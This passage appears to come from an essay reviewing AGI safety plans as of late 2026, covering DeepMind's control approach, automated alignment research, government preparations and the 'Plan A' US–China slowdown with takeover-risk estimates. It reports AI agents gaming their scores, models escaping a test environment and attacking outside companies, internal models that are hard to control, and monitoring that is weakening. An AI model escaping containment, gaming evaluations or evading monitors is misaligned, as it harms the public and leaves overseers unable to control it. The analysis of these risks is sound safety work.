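Google DeepMind's researchers made a similar choice for the company's main safety programme. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they want "anytime" safeguards, which the company could put in place quickly if it had to. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a stricter standard than the one used here.

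They concentrate on two dangers. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. The company tests each model for dangerous abilities. If it finds one, it limits access to the model, watches for attempts at misuse and protects the weights. A red team then tries to defeat these safeguards, with advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

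The other danger is misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does harm its developers did not intend. The first defence is better training. People cannot easily grade work they do not understand, so two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. For the second defence, the company assumes that training has failed and treats the model like an untrusted employee. It limits what the model can reach and records what it does, and a monitor that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

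The approach depends on AI improving without large jumps relative to the compute and research that go into it. It could still work if progress were very fast in calendar time, as long as each generation were similar enough to the last for the company to find flaws before they became disastrous. A training method that suddenly made models much better would weaken this assumption. Algorithmic progress has come in jumps before, although even the move to reasoning models did not immediately make existing safeguards useless.

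Shah and colleagues also describe arguments a company could use to show that a model is safe. The easiest is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They warned in 2025 that this argument might soon stop working, and it no longer works for hacking, since OpenAI's unreleased models attacked outside companies in July 2026. The most reassuring argument would be that researchers understand the model's inner workings well enough to certify it, but they say the field is far from that level of understanding.

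### Why these plans rely on existing methods

A company can attach a monitor to a model it already has. A new theory of how AI systems form goals might give stronger guarantees, but researchers would have to develop it, test it and build it into training. Under the invented distribution, a ten-year research programme that starts at the end of 2026 has about a 54% chance of finishing after AGI arrives, and it contributes almost nothing in the earliest cases.

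Neither plan rules out research that takes longer. Shah and colleagues think others should invest in the mathematics of goal-directed agents, the science of how neural networks learn, and formal proofs about software. They leave this research out of their own plan because a leading company's main plan has to work even if the research is not ready.

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, another plan from the same period, goes further and recommends only work that must be done before AGI, since AGI can do the rest. It advises outside researchers to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that an AI company will use it. By that rule, a simple monitor with an 80% chance of adoption is a better project than a method twice as good with a 20% chance.

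The same post lists preparations that were missing when it appeared. No company had a public plan for what its AI researchers would work on, or a commitment on how much compute safety research would get. A company that gave safety research 25% of its compute would do 250 times as much of it, measured by compute, as one that gave it 0.1%.

These plans share the weakness that people will depend on AI to find replacements if existing methods stop working on more capable models. Shah and colleagues rely on this less than Hobbhahn does, because they see automation as a way to speed up alignment research rather than as its main aim.

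### Whether AI can do the safety research

In Hobbhahn's schedule, AI in 2026 would reliably complete engineering tasks that take a person eight hours and would sometimes produce excellent original research. The engineering part was about right. METR's 80% time horizon reached three hours in April and would have passed eight by about October if it kept doubling every four months. AI has progressed more slowly at original research, as Epoch AI's test of invention showed.

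Safety research is easier to automate when researchers already know how to measure the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, revealing private information and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and tried again. The score for each test was:

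**share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)**

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements across three to five tests, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults that the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Running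 five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the fully trained version Anthropic released. The score covers only the same ten faults.

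The agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught these cases but note that the agents were not trying hard to hide them. They also warn that some faults have no test yet, and that others may appear only after days of work, which would make each experiment much slower.

AI is worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The benchmark measures agreement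 with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Still, Baig and colleagues point out that automating safety research will require AI to do tasks like this, where nobody can quickly check the answer.

A company could therefore already use AI to fix known faults within days, but it would still need people to decide which research might reveal unknown ones. This supports the part of Hobbhahn's plan that uses AI as a fast assistant, but does not yet support leaving a century of research to AI.

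Hobbhahn's plan relies first on visible reasoning, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that this safeguard is becoming less dependable. Under the plan, companies should now be preparing to make control their main defence.

### What companies have ready

Leading AI companies have safety frameworks, in which they promise to test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. *TasteVal* (2026) cites version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated April 2026. Companies already use tests, monitors and access limits. Their promises about higher thresholds are harder to rely on, partly because it can be unclear whether a model has crossed one, as with Anthropic's July models.

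Containment has failed at least once, when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July. A plan that depends on using a powerful model internally while keeping it under control has to prevent such escapes.

Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, both companies have found some of these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. We can't tell from employees' doubts which safeguards fail, but these employees would have to carry out a plan like Hobbhahn's.

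Security is the preparation least likely to be ready by the end of 2027. Hobbhahn thought companies probably could not meet all of RAND's level 5 recommendations within two or three years. A company that began at the end of 2026 would need until at least the end of 2028, and probably longer, so it would have to choose which protections to finish first.

### What governments have ready

The nearest deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

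Neither deadline has passed, so these are still promises. The order is also awkward, because the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for the standards. Even if everyone is on time, 11 months will remain before the end of 2027, the early end of the range for the 10th percentile date. In that time, auditors would have to learn how each company works, gain access to its unreleased models and report problems early enough for someone to fix them.

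Defence planning is at an early stage too. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on future AI, including AGI. The committee can identify which military systems AGI would threaten, but the armed forces would then have to change those systems and practise using them.

The United States also announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack. To be useful, it needs staff who can answer at any hour and an agreed definition of an incident. American officials also can't warn China about an incident unless the company involved tells them about it.

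Britain's institute is closer to a working capacity because its staff already test leading models. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A government starting now probably could not build an equivalent within a year, but it could arrange to share results with the institute.

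### Moving the date instead

Governments could also try to delay the most dangerous stages of AI development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China together delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human experts, from 2030 to 2040. In its announcement, the group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

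In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo sets out four principles for the agreement:

- Countries prohibit the rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI.
- Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in many countries may catch up with the leaders.
- If the agreement collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity that the other has added since it began.

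*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the steps. In 2029 the owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold. Each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while engineers install devices that can detect it. Research restarts in 2030 under the four principles. In 2035, when AI matches top experts in every field, developers pause again and use those AIs to work on alignment. AGI as defined here would therefore arrive by about 2035 even if the plan succeeded, and the longer delay applies to what comes after it.

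Verification is possible because chips are hard to hide. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the verification equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars. Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has the equivalent of about 53 million H100s by the end of 2026, the remaining 1.5% would be about 800,000, nearly half of what OpenAI had a year earlier. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with only that many chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

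This is one reason the plan does not call for a much longer delay. Alexander also expects the agreement to break down eventually, as the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia did, and expects better algorithms to make dangerous AI possible on hardware too small to track.

Eli Lifland compared Plan A with the alternatives, assuming that someone attempts each from early 2029. The table gives Lifland's estimates as Hamamoto reports them, except for the last column, which gives the range across five of the scenario's authors.

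| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage Chinese projects and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses some of its lead for safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
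| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, and the authors' estimates differ widely. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% under an earlier version of Plan A, whereas Lifland's figures imply 28%.

The estimates suggest that planners should both try to slow AI down and prepare for a race. Making Plan A one percentage point more likely, and Plan D one point less likely, would raise the overall chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 points. Making Plan D one percentage point safer would raise that chance by 0.25 to 0.5 points, because Plan D is much more likely to happen than Plan A. Work on monitoring and control, which Hobbhahn's plan emphasises, could therefore be about as valuable as work on an agreement if the two improvements are equally hard to achieve.

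### Objections to Plan A

Many critics think the plan is politically unrealistic. Semafor's commentary compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside greed and personal interest. Kokotajlo replied that the group's goal was careful analysis, and that others might turn it into something more persuasive.

Friedman makes a more specific criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that inspections cannot settle which country should be ahead. China would want access to American research and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. An agreement that preserved a large American lead would look to China like containment. This seems to be the plan's hardest problem, because better inspection technology would not solve it. The plan's authors reply that China is losing the race and the United States fears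 losing control of AI, so both could prefer a tie. But American leaders would prefer a tie only if they came to fear their own AI more than China's.

Publishing research could also defeat the purpose of controlling chips. In the comments on *AI 2040*, one reader argued that someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that Plan A would let everyone read about it. The reader would restrict the spread of new methods instead. Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which fits what Gundlach and colleagues found about past progress. Secrecy also has risks, because two governments that both knew such an algorithm could each run it without the other finding out.

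Other critics reject the plan's view of the danger. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks the plan does too little. He expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and would prefer to halt development completely. Hobbhahn first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, but later took this as a sign of how hard the problem is.

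Plan A's main weakness for the earliest case is its schedule. The scenario's agreement begins in 2029, but Lifland and colleagues now expect fully automated AI research in 2027. Alexander estimates that the inspection technology would take one to two years to develop. If work began at the end of 2026, the technology would be ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

Kokotajlo now favours starting with domestic regulation and then inviting China to match it, which would avoid waiting for a treaty. One option is to make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. A company could switch its chips to serving customers within weeks, but Congress would first have to pass the rule. The limit would also slow safety research unless that were exempt, and if it were, inspectors would need a way to tell it apart from work that makes AI more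 capable.
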